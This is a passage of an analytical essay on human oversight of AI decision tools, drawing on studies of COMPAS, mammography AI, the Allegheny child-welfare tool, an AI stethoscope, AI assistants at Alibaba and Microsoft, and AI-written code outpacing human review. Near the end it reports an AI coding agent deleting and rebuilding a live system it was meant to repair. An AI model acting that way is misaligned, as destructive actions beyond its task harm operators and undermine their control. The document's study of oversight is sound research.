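Defenders of oversight can reply that people make mistakes without AI too. *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*, a Danish study of 257,671 mammograms, found that the first radiologist to read each one caught only 63.7% of cancers. A tool that missed a quarter of them would have caught more. The court in *Loomis* similarly noted that many criminal justice decisions have depended on a judge's intuition or an officer's usual practice.

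The reply is right that a tool should be compared with the process it would replace, not with perfection. But someone has to make that comparison, which is suitability analysis, and the result can be mixed. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, an AI system detected 9.33 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 7.54 for the first radiologist, but it would have recalled 6.5% of the women instead of 5.5%. A screening programme has to decide whether the extra cancers detected justify the extra recalls. In Wisconsin, nobody had compared sentencing with COMPAS to sentencing without it, so the fact that judges make mistakes was not yet a reason to use it.

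A more practical reply is that naming a decider is quick, while judging the task is slow and people dispute the results. An insurer can name a reviewer in an afternoon, but the main result of the Swedish trial came out nearly five years after the first woman took part. Researchers have disagreed about COMPAS. Those advising California's prison system in 2007 found no sound evidence that it predicted reoffending there and could not recommend it. In 2010, researchers in a second study for the same system called it reliable, although its violence scale fell short of the usual standard. An agency that waited for researchers to agree might wait forever, and people would suffer from the old process in the meantime.

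This is a good reason to use a promising tool with a reviewer when mistakes are easy to undo. It is a weaker reason when mistakes are hard to undo, because an agency that is unsure about a tool can decide not to use it yet. A temporary reviewer may also get worse at the job. Spatola found that people came to rely more over time on systems that gave them direct answers, and then failed to notice even obvious errors.

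Green's argument is least effective against the objection that some decisions call for a person, however accurate the machine is. Before sending someone to prison, a judge should listen to them and give reasons, and many people would object to a machine making that decision even if it made fewer mistakes. Green largely agrees. He accepts that justice for individuals requires human judgement when a decision involves ethics and context, and cites research in which people found it dehumanising to be evaluated by an algorithm.

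But respect for the defendant requires more than having a human sign the decision. In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) argues that research on oversight concentrates on the professional who uses the AI, and that researchers should also examine whether the person affected can understand and question the decision. A human judge sentenced Loomis, but Loomis could not find out how COMPAS had weighed his record. If dignity is the reason for having a human decide, that human has to be able to explain the decision and change it in response to what the defendant says. This may be a reason to withhold even an accurate score from the judge.

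### Cost, speed and the burden of proof

Naming a decider costs little at first, but the insurer has to pay for review for as long as it uses the system. At eight minutes a file, reviewing 1,200 files takes the nurse 160 hours a month. Following up 1,200 past patients to see how they managed at home, at 40 minutes each, would take 800 hours, as much as five months of review. The insurer would then know whether the predictions were any good, which it could not learn from five months of the nurse's signatures. Analysis can also show where review is unnecessary. The Swedish radiologists did about 48,000 fewer readings in the AI group than in the other group, and the trial gave hospitals reason to think this was safe.

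Naming a decider remains faster than judging the task after the launch. A software update calls for new tests, but the nurse's designation stays in force because it never depended on how good the software was. The Swedish trial evaluated version 1.7.0 of Transpara, so a hospital buying a later version has to judge how far the results still apply.

The two approaches also put the burden of proof on different parties. When an organisation relies on a named decider, the person harmed usually has to show that the decider did something wrong. In Wisconsin, a defendant who says that a judge relied on an improper factor must prove it by "clear and convincing evidence", which is difficult when the tool's formula is a trade secret. Green would make the agency justify the tool before using it. This is fairer to the people affected, who have less information and never chose the tool. However, an agency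 could miss out on a useful tool because it couldn't afford a good study, and a small town would find it harder to pay for one than a national government would.

After a failure, an organisation with only a sign-off log will naturally ask whether the person who signed should have noticed the problem. If it stops there, it may learn only that its staff should be more careful. If it had recorded how accurate it expected the tool to be, for which patients, and on what evidence, it could also find out which of those assumptions was wrong. The Robodebt inquiry had to reconstruct this kind of information afterwards from more than 958,000 documents and 303 hours of hearings, according to Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). The inquiry recommended that agencies record the basis for their assumptions when they develop similar measures.

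Written assumptions may show that the insurer never tested its system on patients who live alone, but they can't explain why the nurse missed the stairs in this patient's file. For that, the insurer needs the case record and the nurse's account.

### An order both sides could accept

People who favour designation and people who favour suitability analysis could agree on most of a sequence like this:

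1. The organisation names a senior person who will answer for the choice to use the tool.
2. That person rules out uses that are unlawful, that would be unjust at any level of accuracy, or that rest on a method which cannot answer the question. Robodebt would have ended here.
3. Staff test the tool, together with its reviewers, against the existing process, which goes on making the real decisions. COMPAS would have waited here until someone had tested it in Wisconsin.
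4. The organisation decides which decisions need a person, whether to catch errors or out of respect for those affected, and names that person. Breast screening needs a radiologist, but a spam filter needs nobody to approve each message.
5. Staff monitor the results, and repeat the tests when the tool or its use changes.

They would still disagree about what to do until the third step is finished. Someone who trusts reviewers would start using the tool with a nurse in charge, while Green would wait for evidence. The insurer could compromise by letting the system recommend approvals now, with the nurse free to disagree, and waiting until the tests are finished to let it recommend denials, which are harder to undo.

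## How workers adapt AI tools to their work

The insurer's managers may plan how nurses should use the system, but each nurse has to get through sixty files a day. Workers adapt when they change a tool, how they use it, or their own routines to get their work done. For example, a nurse might open only the denials or keep a private list of problem cases.

| Adaptation | What a nurse might do | What the insurer's records would show |
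|---|---|---|
| Changing the tool | Persuade the software team to add a question about stairs | A request and a new version |
| Changing the routine | Phone every patient who lives alone before signing | Slower work, with no reason given |
| Using the tool selectively | Follow it on hip operations but not on strokes | Overrides that cluster by diagnosis, if anyone looks |
| Working around or abandoning it | Report a walking aid the patient doesn't have, because the system then predicts a longer stay | A nurse who agrees with the system |

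Nurses normally need permission to change the software, so managers hear about it. They may never hear about the other adaptations.

The organisational researcher Wanda Orlikowski gave the standard argument for studying how people use a technology as well as the technology itself. In *Using Technology and Constituting Structures* (2000), she distinguished a technology as its makers build it from a "technology-in-practice", the pattern people create by repeatedly using it in a particular way. In one of her cases, Lotus Notes, a program for sharing documents and discussions, had different effects on two groups at a large consulting firm. Technical staff used it to work together, while many consultants barely used it or used it only to speed up their own work.

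If Orlikowski is right, nobody can tell whether the insurer's system helps nurses without knowing how the nurses use it. Her idea explains why the same tool can have different results in two offices. It doesn't predict which office will do better, so the rest of the argument has to rely on field evidence.

### Overrides in Allegheny County

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff at a child welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has given most reports a score from 1 to 20, based on county records. One model estimates the chance that the county will place a child outside the home, and another estimates the chance of a further report. The worker sees the highest score for any child involved. If the placement score is 18 or more, the worker can decline to investigate only with a supervisor's approval.

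The county later discovered that some of the scores had been wrong because a technical fault made database queries return zeros where the records contained other values. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones workers had seen. Workers were less likely to follow the tool when the displayed score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

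They could do this because they had heard the call and could look up the records that the tool had misread. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*, which summarises the study, notes that the faulty inputs included families' history with child welfare services, and that workers could find the correct history themselves. A worker who saw a low score next to a long history had good reason to ignore the score.

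The study is limited evidence that review works. Most of the wrong scores were close to the right ones, so workers seldom saw a badly misleading number. A "right" score was also only the one the model should have produced, and the model itself could be mistaken about a child. Workers may sometimes have overridden a wrong score because of what the caller told them, without suspecting the score was wrong, though the reason for the override makes little difference to the child.

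According to *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023), Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues found that decisions based on the Allegheny tool alone would have been racially biased, and that workers reduced the bias by overriding it. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that introducing the tool did not significantly change racial disparities. The two results are compatible because Cheng and colleagues compared workers' decisions with the tool's alone, while De-Arteaga and colleagues compared decisions before and after the county introduced it. If workers offset a tool's bias, disparities can stay about the same as they were before the tool.

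AI tools can also help correct workers' decisions. In *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, giving workers access to a risk score reduced racial disparities in investigations of low-risk children. So it isn't safe to assume that correction always runs in one direction.

### Judges who depart from risk scores

In the studies of American judges that De-Arteaga and colleagues review, risk scores either had no effect on incarceration or had a much smaller effect than the sharp, permanent reduction many reformers expected. This was largely because judges varied so much in how far they followed the scores.

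Uneven compliance can also widen racial gaps. De-Arteaga and colleagues summarise research on this, including work by Albright and by Stevenson and Doleac. In one study, the racial gap in incarceration grew after a risk assessment tool was introduced, for two reasons. Judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more often. Judges also overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often for Black defendants than for white ones, so Black defendants were less likely to benefit from a favourable score.

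Judges have other information too, so access to it can't fully explain the difference between them and the hotline workers. The kind of mistake probably matters. A zero in place of a family's history can be checked against a record, but a judge who thinks a "low risk" defendant is dangerous has to rely on an impression, which may be biased. Judges may also have more to fear from releasing someone who reoffends than from jailing someone who wouldn't have. None of these studies tested the explanations against each other, and they measured different things, so they don't show that caseworkers are generally better than judges at overriding recommendations.

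People can also be selective about which errors they correct. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe research in Maryland, where officials sometimes miscalculated the recommended sentence. For violent offences, judges tended to accept recommendations that were mistakenly lenient but discount those that were mistakenly harsh.

The insurer's nurses could resemble either group. A nurse who phones the patient and learns about the stairs has a fact the system lacked. One who approves more care because a patient "sounds frail" may be right, but may also hear frailty more readily in some patients than in others. To know which kind of override it was getting, the insurer would have to compare overrides across groups of patients and find out what happened to those patients.

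### The TRICORDER trial

Workers who are free to override a tool are often also free not to use it. The TRICORDER trial tested an AI stethoscope in British general practice. The device records a patient's heartbeat and its electrical signal for 15 seconds, and three algorithms then check for signs of a weakly pumping heart, an irregular rhythm called atrial fibrillation, and valve disease.

Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues (2026), in *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)*, randomly assigned 205 practices, giving clinicians in 96 of them the stethoscopes and training while the other 109 carried on as usual. Under the protocol, clinicians used the device at their own discretion. The main outcome was the rate of new heart failure diagnoses among all registered patients, whether or not a clinician had examined them with the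 device.

After 12 months, practices with the stethoscopes had diagnosed heart failure at a rate 6% lower than the others, with a plausible range from 14% lower to 2% higher.

The practices hardly used the device. Their 972 users recorded 12,725 examinations, or about 13 each. Even if every examination was of a different person, that is under 2% of the 701,933 registered patients. According to the British Heart Foundation's *AI stethoscope can detect three heart conditions in 15 seconds*, 70% of the practices had stopped using the device or were using it infrequently after 12 months. In *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions*, Kelshiker told Medcalf that the device added steps to routine care and did not work well with electronic health records. The fall in use was measured, but the reasons for it come from clinicians' reports.

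Headlines in 2025 had been much more positive because the researchers first presented a different comparison. Patients examined with the stethoscope were 2.33 times as likely to receive a heart failure diagnosis as similar patients elsewhere. StatsChat's *Waiting for the details* (2026), by the biostatistician Thomas Lumley, explains why this is weaker evidence. The researchers had enough data on only about half of the examined patients and had to find comparable patients in the other practices, so they were no longer comparing randomly assigned groups. If doctors used the device mainly on patients they already suspected of having heart problems, those patients would receive more diagnoses even if the device did nothing. Matching patients on age and medical history cannot fully remove that problem, because a doctor's suspicion may not be in the records.

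Hinze's *Use of AI-enabled stethoscopes in primary care examined* describes a trial of 357 patients with only 13 cases of audible valve disease. An AI stethoscope detected 12 of these cases (92.3%), while an ordinary one detected six (46.2%). Trained study coordinators, not the patients' doctors, used the AI device, so the results give an idea of what the technology can do when someone uses it reliably.

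A busy doctor might reasonably decide that the stethoscope wasn't worth the trouble. According to the British Heart Foundation, two-thirds of the patients it flagged for heart failure turned out not to have it, so each flag could mean more tests and worry for a healthy patient. TRICORDER cannot show how many doctors decided against using the device and how many forgot. *AI and Primary Care*, a review of research in general practice, found that clinicians adopted tools more readily when these fitted their routines, as we would expect if Kelshiker's explanation is right.

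Safeguards can fall out of use in the same way. The insurer could give nurses a button that opens the physiotherapist's notes, but if the notes take two minutes to load, most nurses may stop using it within months. The insurer could still truthfully tell a regulator that every nurse has access to the notes.

### Selective use at Alibaba

*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 5,940 customer service agents at Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, who had been in the job for less than a year. For four weeks in early 2024, about half of them, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that suggested what a customer's problem was and how to solve it. The agents could accept, edit or ignore each suggestion.

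Agents used the assistant in only 21.5% of chats. About 18% of agents with access never used it, and 6% used it in every chat. Agents sent suggestions unchanged about three times as often as they edited them.

Access to the assistant reduced the time agents took to identify a problem by 7.9% and the length of a chat by 1.1%. Average customer ratings rose by 0.042 points on a five-point scale. But customers were just as likely to come back with the same problem within three days, which happened after 38% of chats. Ni and colleagues suggest this is because the assistant did not give agents any new powers. Alibaba's rules still determined which refunds and exchanges they could offer. Similarly, if AI helped an insurer's nurses write kinder denial letters, patients might rate the letters more highly without getting any more care.

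The agents used only some of the AI's suggestions, and they weren't very good at picking the right ones. Ni and colleagues checked whether the problem in each suggestion matched the one the agent recorded at the end of the chat. The agents with the lowest earlier ratings used 40.4% of suggestions that matched and 37.0% of those that didn't. For the highest-rated agents, the figures were 19.7% and 15.5%. An agent's earlier rating therefore predicted whether they used a suggestion much better than whether the suggestion matched. This is a rough test, because an agent who accepts a wrong suggestion may also record the wrong problem. Still, workers who use a tool selectively don't necessarily use it at the right times.

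Ni and colleagues estimate that access to the assistant raised ratings by 0.81 points in the lowest-rated fifth of agents and lowered them by 0.28 in the highest-rated fifth. With access, the top agents' customers also returned slightly more often with the same problem. The proposed explanation is that the assistant disrupted good habits. Agents handle several chats at once, and top agents who used the assistant spent more time in other chats, so customers waited longer for replies. The increase in time spent in other chats was only weakly significant.

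These group estimates need more caution than the overall averages. People with unusually high ratings one month tend to score closer to average the next, whatever tools they have. Ratings for top agents with the assistant fell by about 0.16 points, so an estimated effect of −0.28 implies that top agents without it improved by about 0.12. Ratings for the weakest agents with the assistant rose by 0.80, nearly the whole estimated effect, so those without it can hardly have improved. Both are the opposite of what one would normally expect. The pattern may be real, but another company should test it before taking the assistant away from its best staff.

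### Habits that need colleagues

Workers can make some adaptations alone, while others require the whole office to change. Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) studied both kinds in *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, using Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into programs for email, meetings and documents. Between September 2023 and October 2024, 66 large firms recruited 7,137 workers and gave a randomly chosen half access to Copilot for six months. Microsoft sells Copilot and employs several of the researchers. Microsoft's software recorded how workers spent their time, so the results do not rely on workers' own estimates.

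Workers with access to Copilot spent 1.3 fewer hours a week on email. Those who used it in at least half of the weeks saved an estimated 3.6 hours a week, or 31%, and answered about as many email threads as before. Time in meetings did not change significantly, even though workers used Copilot in meetings more than anywhere else.

Dillon and colleagues think coordination explains the difference. Anyone can change how they deal with their own inbox, but a team has to agree to shorten a meeting or stop holding it. The median worker had only one close colleague with Copilot, and so had few people to experiment with. The explanation is plausible but not well tested. Workers who had more close colleagues with Copilot did not change their meetings either, though even in that group only 37% of close colleagues had access on average.

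Better meetings may also lead some people to hold more of them. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025) analyzed over 6,000 workers at 56 firms and found that meeting time fell significantly in as many firms as it rose. An average change of about zero could therefore hide firms that adapted in opposite directions.

Copilot use also varied widely between firms. At one firm, workers with access used it in 6.3% of weeks on average, and at another in 75%. A worker's employer explained about 26% of the variation in use, compared with 12% for their earlier work habits. Dillon and colleagues could not observe why firms differed, but suggest training and management as possible reasons.

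A nurse can decide alone to read the file before the recommendation, but can't get clinics to send their notes earlier or make the insurer lower the quota. If the system's main faults come from missing notes and too little time, the nurse's adaptations won't fix most of them. The Copilot study can't show whether such adaptations improve decisions, because it measured time, not the quality of the work.

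### When output rises faster than review

When AI helps some people produce more, it leaves others with more to check. This is easy to see at software companies because their systems record each step. A programmer proposes a code change in a "pull request", which a colleague normally reviews before it takes effect. A pull request written by AI is much like a recommendation waiting for the nurse's signature.

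*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a medium-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of completed pull requests per engineer within a year. The company reached that goal in the tenth month, by which time about 90% of pull requests were labeled as written by AI.

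The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated review by AI | 19% | 84% |

For every 100 pull requests the company used to have, it now had about 310. The number with no human review rose from about 11 to 99. The number with written human comments also rose, from 39 to about 65, so reviewers were doing more careful reviews in total, but they couldn't keep up with the volume. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

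When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-written were about as likely as others to get a human review, and they took about 20% longer to go from first review to completion. This suggests that the main problem was volume, rather than the excessive trust in AI that people often show in laboratory studies. The company adapted by sending work to automated reviewers and, towards the end, letting some changes through without a person's approval.

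Quality did not obviously suffer. The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to fix bugs than to add features soon after an AI-written change. The researchers treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, not as proof that the code is as good. Security holes and code that is hard to maintain can take years to cause trouble. Alternatively, much of the old human review may have achieved little. Which explanation is right can't be determined from the company's records. The company was also an unusually keen adopter of AI, so results may differ elsewhere.

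Open-source projects show a similar but less consistent pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations working on AI. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests without signs of AI use, and the rate for those with such signs was typically about 8 percentage points lower. That gap disappears when the analysis gives each contributor equal weight, so a few very active contributors may account for it. Among contributors labelled "fleet operators", the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

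*On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most AI-assisted pull requests closed without an explicit review. Developers who owned none of the code had their AI-assisted changes approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members did. For changes written without AI, non-owners waited longer. Projects may not record every time someone looks at a change, so these figures could understate how much people check.

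A bottleneck can also hold work back. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers and compared those who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. AI tools raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by 180%, but the number of projects developers worked on rose by only 50%, and the number of software releases by 30%.

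Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before, *X*, with human effort, *H*. They estimate that the two are poor substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. If both have equal weight, which is an assumption made here for simplicity, the output of a stage is

*Y* = (½*X*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3).

When *X* and *H* are both 1, *Y* is 1. If AI raises *X* to 2.8 and people put in the same effort, *Y* rises only to about 1.24. *Y* never exceeds 1.26, however large *X* becomes. On these numbers, nearly tripling the files that reach the nurse would increase the number of properly reviewed decisions by about a quarter.

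In the model, work that people can't finish doesn't get released. A real company can also release it with less review, as the company studied by He and colleagues did. An insurer under pressure would find this attractive, because a thinner review is much harder to notice than a delay.

Demirer and colleagues did not assign the tools at random and had little information about quality, and public code leaves out most software that companies write for themselves. But if their findings are even roughly right, it makes sense for organisations to do what Demirer suggested to Eastwood in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* and move resources to the later stages, where work now piles up.

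### Whether adaptation makes up for poor fit

Experienced staff can sometimes make a badly fitting tool work, as its defenders often say they will. The Allegheny workers made up for faulty scores, and people in a small trial at an American university turned imperfect output into something useful. In that trial, Mahinpei, Dean and colleagues (2026, *AI Assistance for Discretionary Work*) gave 11 teaching assistants AI drafts of feedback on randomly chosen student answers. Feedback was optional, but the assistants were 10.8 percentage points more likely to write it when they had a draft. Students rated the feedback about as useful as before.

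In interviews, the assistants described the drafts as starting points that they checked and rewrote. They spent about 10.6 seconds longer per answer when they had a draft, which adds up to almost three hours over 1,000 answers. The extra time may be worthwhile, since students got more feedback. But a university that introduced the drafts to save time would not have saved any, and would have found this out only by measuring it.

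Workers can fix only the problems they can see and have the power to change. Alibaba's agents could rewrite a message but not the refund rules. The insurer's nurse can phone a patient and learn that there are stairs at home, but one call won't show that the system underestimates recovery times for everyone who lives alone. The nurse would still lack that information even if the poor task-technology fit were described as "flexible".

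When workers make up for a system's fault, they can also hide it. Suppose the system wrongly recommends denial for 50 patients in every 1,000, and nurses catch 30 of these errors by phoning patients who live alone. If the nurses record 30 overrides with reasons, the insurer can see the pattern and fix the software. But if they get those approvals by reporting walking aids that don't exist, the insurer will see only 20 wrongful denials in its records, and the system will seem to need little correction. A manager might then raise the quota to 70 files a day. The nurses would have no time for phone calls, so they would let all 50 wrongful denials through, and the system would suddenly seem worse.

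Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, argue that this is common. Workers who quietly correct AI systems make them look reliable, they say, and the systems get the credit while the workers take the blame when a correction fails. This extends Elish's moral crumple zone, which concerns blame after an accident, to the daily work of preventing one. Medsker and Virmani support their argument with examples but don't measure the pattern. None of the trials described here counted the errors workers repaired without recording them. Such a count would be difficult because workers who hide a repair from their manager may also hide it from a researcher.

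There is also little direct evidence on how much of this work is unpaid. Mahinpei and colleagues review older research on "invisible work", such as the coordination nurses do in hospitals, which organisations depend on but often don't measure or reward. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of activity outside normal hours rose from 7% to 11%, but those figures cover all kinds of work, and nobody knows how much of it was fixing or checking AI output.

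Interviews give a better sense of why workers might keep quiet about whether they use AI. *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes an organisation's decision to provide a tool from a professional's decision to use it. The study draws on interviews with 16 people in medicine, law, journalism and the public sector, including some researchers who work closely with such professionals. One participant said it was now "a little shameful" to use ChatGPT for legal work. People who feel that way may use the tool without telling anyone, while others may quietly ignore a tool they are supposed to use. The study can identify reasons like these, but 16 interviews are too few to show how common they are.

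Ignoring a tool is harder when the employer requires it. For *Understanding Collaboration between Professional Designers and Decision-making AI*, Ogawa, Okafuji and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 designers at an advertising company that had used AI to score their designs for more than four years. The scores sometimes conflicted with the designers' judgement. The paper also cites earlier research in which some manual workers responded to data-driven tools by building a "shadow system", an informal way of working alongside the official one.

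A shadow system may be better than the official one and still leave the worker exposed to blame. If a nurse's private list of problem cases contains patients' names, it may break privacy rules. If the nurse gets a patient extra days of care by reporting a walking aid that doesn't exist, the insurer can call it falsification, even if the patient needed all of those days. The insurer never approved these practices, so it can disown them when they fail, even after benefiting from them.

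A case at Amazon shows how quickly a person can be blamed for an AI tool's actions. Medsker and Virmani describe a 13-hour outage in December 2025, when the company's coding agent, Kiro, deleted and rebuilt a live system it was supposed to repair. Amazon called this "user error" because an engineer's permissions had been too broad. The company required two people to approve changes made by human engineers but had not extended that rule to agents. It isn't clear whether the broad permissions were this engineer's own shortcut or normal practice, which would affect how much blame the engineer deserved.

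A nurse who spends eight minutes on a file, as the quota requires, and misses a problem such as stairs can at least cite the quota. If the nurse instead phones forty patients without permission and forgets another, they may have to explain both the missed call and the unauthorized ones.

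## What gives a named reviewer real control

If phoning patients prevents wrongful denials, the insurer can make the calls part of the nurse's job. It would have to allow time for them, let the nurse act on the answers, and find out whether the calls help patients. A reviewer's control over AI recommendations depends largely on arrangements like these, which an organisation can provide and check.

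*Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation report by the Financial Stability Board (FSB), calls oversight meaningful when people have "sufficient ability, authority, and incentive to intervene". It says that approving a health insurance claim, for example, may need a human in the loop because accuracy matters more than speed. The FSB, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, presents its practices as non-binding options.

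### Five conditions an organisation can check

| Condition | What the insurer could provide | What it could check |
|---|---|---|
| Time | More minutes for the files that matter most | How many known errors nurses catch at different speeds |
| Independent evidence | The physiotherapist's notes and a call to the patient | How often nurses use facts the system didn't have |
| Power to refuse | An override that takes effect at once | How often managers reverse overrides, and what happens to the nurses who made them |
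| Skill | Practice on old cases with known outcomes | Results on cases the nurse hasn't seen before |
| Feedback | Reports on how patients managed at home | Whether the reports also cover recommendations the nurse accepted |

Giving reviewers more time doesn't always require a lower quota. Suppose the system recommends denial in 18 of a nurse's 60 daily files. The nurse could spend 20 minutes on each of those and still have almost three minutes for each of the other 42. To find out whether 20 minutes is enough, the insurer could give nurses old files that contain known errors and count how many they catch in 8, 20 and 40 minutes. If they catch no more in 40 minutes than in 8, the files probably lack the evidence that would reveal the errors, and the insurer should fix that first.

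Independent evidence means facts that the system didn't use. Making reviewers reach their own answer before they see the recommendation is a poor substitute, because it gives them no new facts. A nurse working from a file that leaves out the stairs still doesn't know about them, even when deciding first. Deciding first also did not help in the heart-sound trial.

A reviewer's power to refuse a recommendation depends on what happens after an override. Requiring a report on every override discourages overrides, so the insurer could instead ask for a one-sentence reason in a random tenth of all decisions, including acceptances. The FSB recommends performance measures that reward the quality of review, and a bonus for the number of files closed would undermine them. Managers still need to correct a nurse who often overrides correct recommendations, but they can do so by looking at many decisions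 together, without punishing a single override made in good faith.

### Why experience may not produce skill

*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, sets out when experience makes people's intuitions trustworthy. Kahneman was known for studying errors of judgement and Klein for studying experts such as firefighters. They largely agreed, although they had expected to disagree.

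Kahneman and Klein concluded that skilled intuition requires an environment regular enough that the available cues reliably indicate what will happen, and an opportunity to learn those regularities through long practice with prompt, clear feedback. A regular environment can still involve chance, as poker does. Long-term political forecasting lacks this regularity, so decades of practice don't help much. They also warn that people can feel confident without having any skill, so an insurer can't identify its best reviewers by asking how sure they are.

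Recovery from a hip operation is probably regular enough to learn something about, since earlier falls and walking distance are informative. But the nurse lacks feedback, because they don't hear about the patients who fall at home. The nurse could therefore sign denials for ten years without getting any better at recognising wrongful ones.

Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of a physician who seemed able to predict which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues with unwashed hands, which gave them the disease. The nurse faces a milder version. If they approve two more weeks for someone who sounds frail, and the patient doesn't fall, the approval will seem right even if the patient would have been fine at home.

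Reporting outcomes to the nurse would help, but slowly. If the system is wrong once in 200 files and the insurer follows up 30 randomly chosen patients a month, each month's sample has about a 14% chance of including an error. An afternoon of practice on past errors mixed with correct recommendations would give the nurse far more to learn from, though the insurer would need to test whether the practice carries over to real files. The insurer should also show the nurse outcomes without the system's original prediction, because the doctors in Viñas's experiments misread patients' results after seeing the AI's labels.

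### Oversight beyond the single case

Even a skilled nurse with plenty of time sees only their own files. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers a framework for dividing oversight among people who see different things. It defines oversight as deliberate activity to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular task, and measures effectiveness by how much that activity reduces the likelihood or severity of harm.

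The framework separates a *task layer*, where people and the AI system do the work, from an *oversight layer*, where people monitor that work and intervene. In Gaube and colleagues' main example, the task is to find brain bleeding on a head scan. An AI tool highlights suspicious regions and gives a probability of bleeding. A radiologist or emergency clinician then interprets the scan and decides on treatment. The tool, the clinicians and the hospital's protocols all belong to the task layer.

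The oversight layer has at least three parts:

- *Real-time oversight* corrects single outputs before they do harm. The radiologist notices that the tool has raised a false alarm, judges it a risk to the patient, and changes the report.
- *Systemic oversight* looks for patterns and changes the system or the way people use it. A clinical safety officer sees on a dashboard that such errors are increasing. A governance committee then limits the tool to certain patients, or the clinical lead suspends it for the affected conditions and informs the vendor.
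- *Compliance oversight* enforces regulations and contracts. A compliance officer uses reports from patients to require that the developer retrain the model.

The layers are roles, so one person can have several. The radiologist does the task when reading the scan and oversees it when correcting the tool. They can also pass on a problem they can't solve, for instance by reporting repeated false alarms to the safety officer.

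The insurer needs systemic oversight because a single nurse catches too few errors to notice a pattern. Suppose a tenth of patients live alone, and the system is wrong for 3% of them but for only about 0.2% of everyone else, or 0.5% overall. A nurse who reviews 1,200 files a month and catches half of the errors will override about two recommendations for patients who live alone and one for somebody else. If the insurer combines one month of records from 20 such nurses, it will see about 36 justified overrides among 2,400 patients who live alone and 24 among the other 21,600. The rate is more than 13 times as high in the first group, a difference that somebody who looks for it will find.

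Gaube and colleagues also list what monitoring and intervention require. The relevant information must be available, and the overseer must notice it, interpret it correctly and be able to act on it. The action must also be feasible in the circumstances. These requirements help identify why a review failed. Training won't help a nurse who missed the stairs because they weren't in the file, and better information about the system won't help a nurse who noticed the stairs but had no time to get the clinic's notes.

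Gaube and colleagues applied a template based on the framework to hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, writing down who did what revealed that two designated overseers might each leave problems to the other. The template is evidently good for finding gaps on paper, but Gaube and colleagues haven't tested whether organisations that use it cause less harm, which is the measure they propose.

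### A trial of nudges for physicians

On-screen warnings are a much easier remedy than longer reviews. *Augmentation or erosion* argues that fluent, assured wording could make people trust weak advice, though the studies it covers did not test this directly. If it is right, warnings may matter more for language models.

In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 72 physicians, all trained in using AI, into two groups. Each physician worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted serious errors in three of these recommendations. The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light. The rating was the average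 of ratings from three language models of different families.

Reviewers scored each physician's reasoning without knowing which group the physician was in. The group given the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a plausible range from 1.4 to 13.9. The trial's registered plan, reproduced on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, was entered before anyone had enrolled and lists both parts of the nudge, so the researchers didn't choose the nudge after seeing the results.

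This is decent evidence that the nudges improved physicians' reasoning, though perhaps only slightly. The 7.6 points are an average over cases with good and bad advice, so they don't show how many more of the planted errors physicians caught. The physicians received both parts of the nudge together, so either one might account for the benefit. Half of the recommendations were wrong, so a warning light had far more chances to help than it would in a hospital where the advice is nearly always right.

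The traffic light is another AI recommendation, about whether to trust the first. If three other models read the patient's insurance file, and the file doesn't mention the stairs, all three could approve the denial and turn the light green. The nurse would then have even less reason to phone.

### Sending human attention where it adds most

Another approach is to ask reviewers to do less, but choose what they do more carefully. READY's policies send whole cases to a person. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, instead choose which *parts* of a case a person should judge, while an AI system assesses all of them. In the simplest version, with one question to ask, the value of asking a person about factor *j* is

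β*ⱼ*² × *Vⱼ*.

Here *Vⱼ* is how much people's judgements of that factor vary in ways the AI's output doesn't predict, and β*ⱼ* is how strongly this unpredicted part is related to the final outcome.

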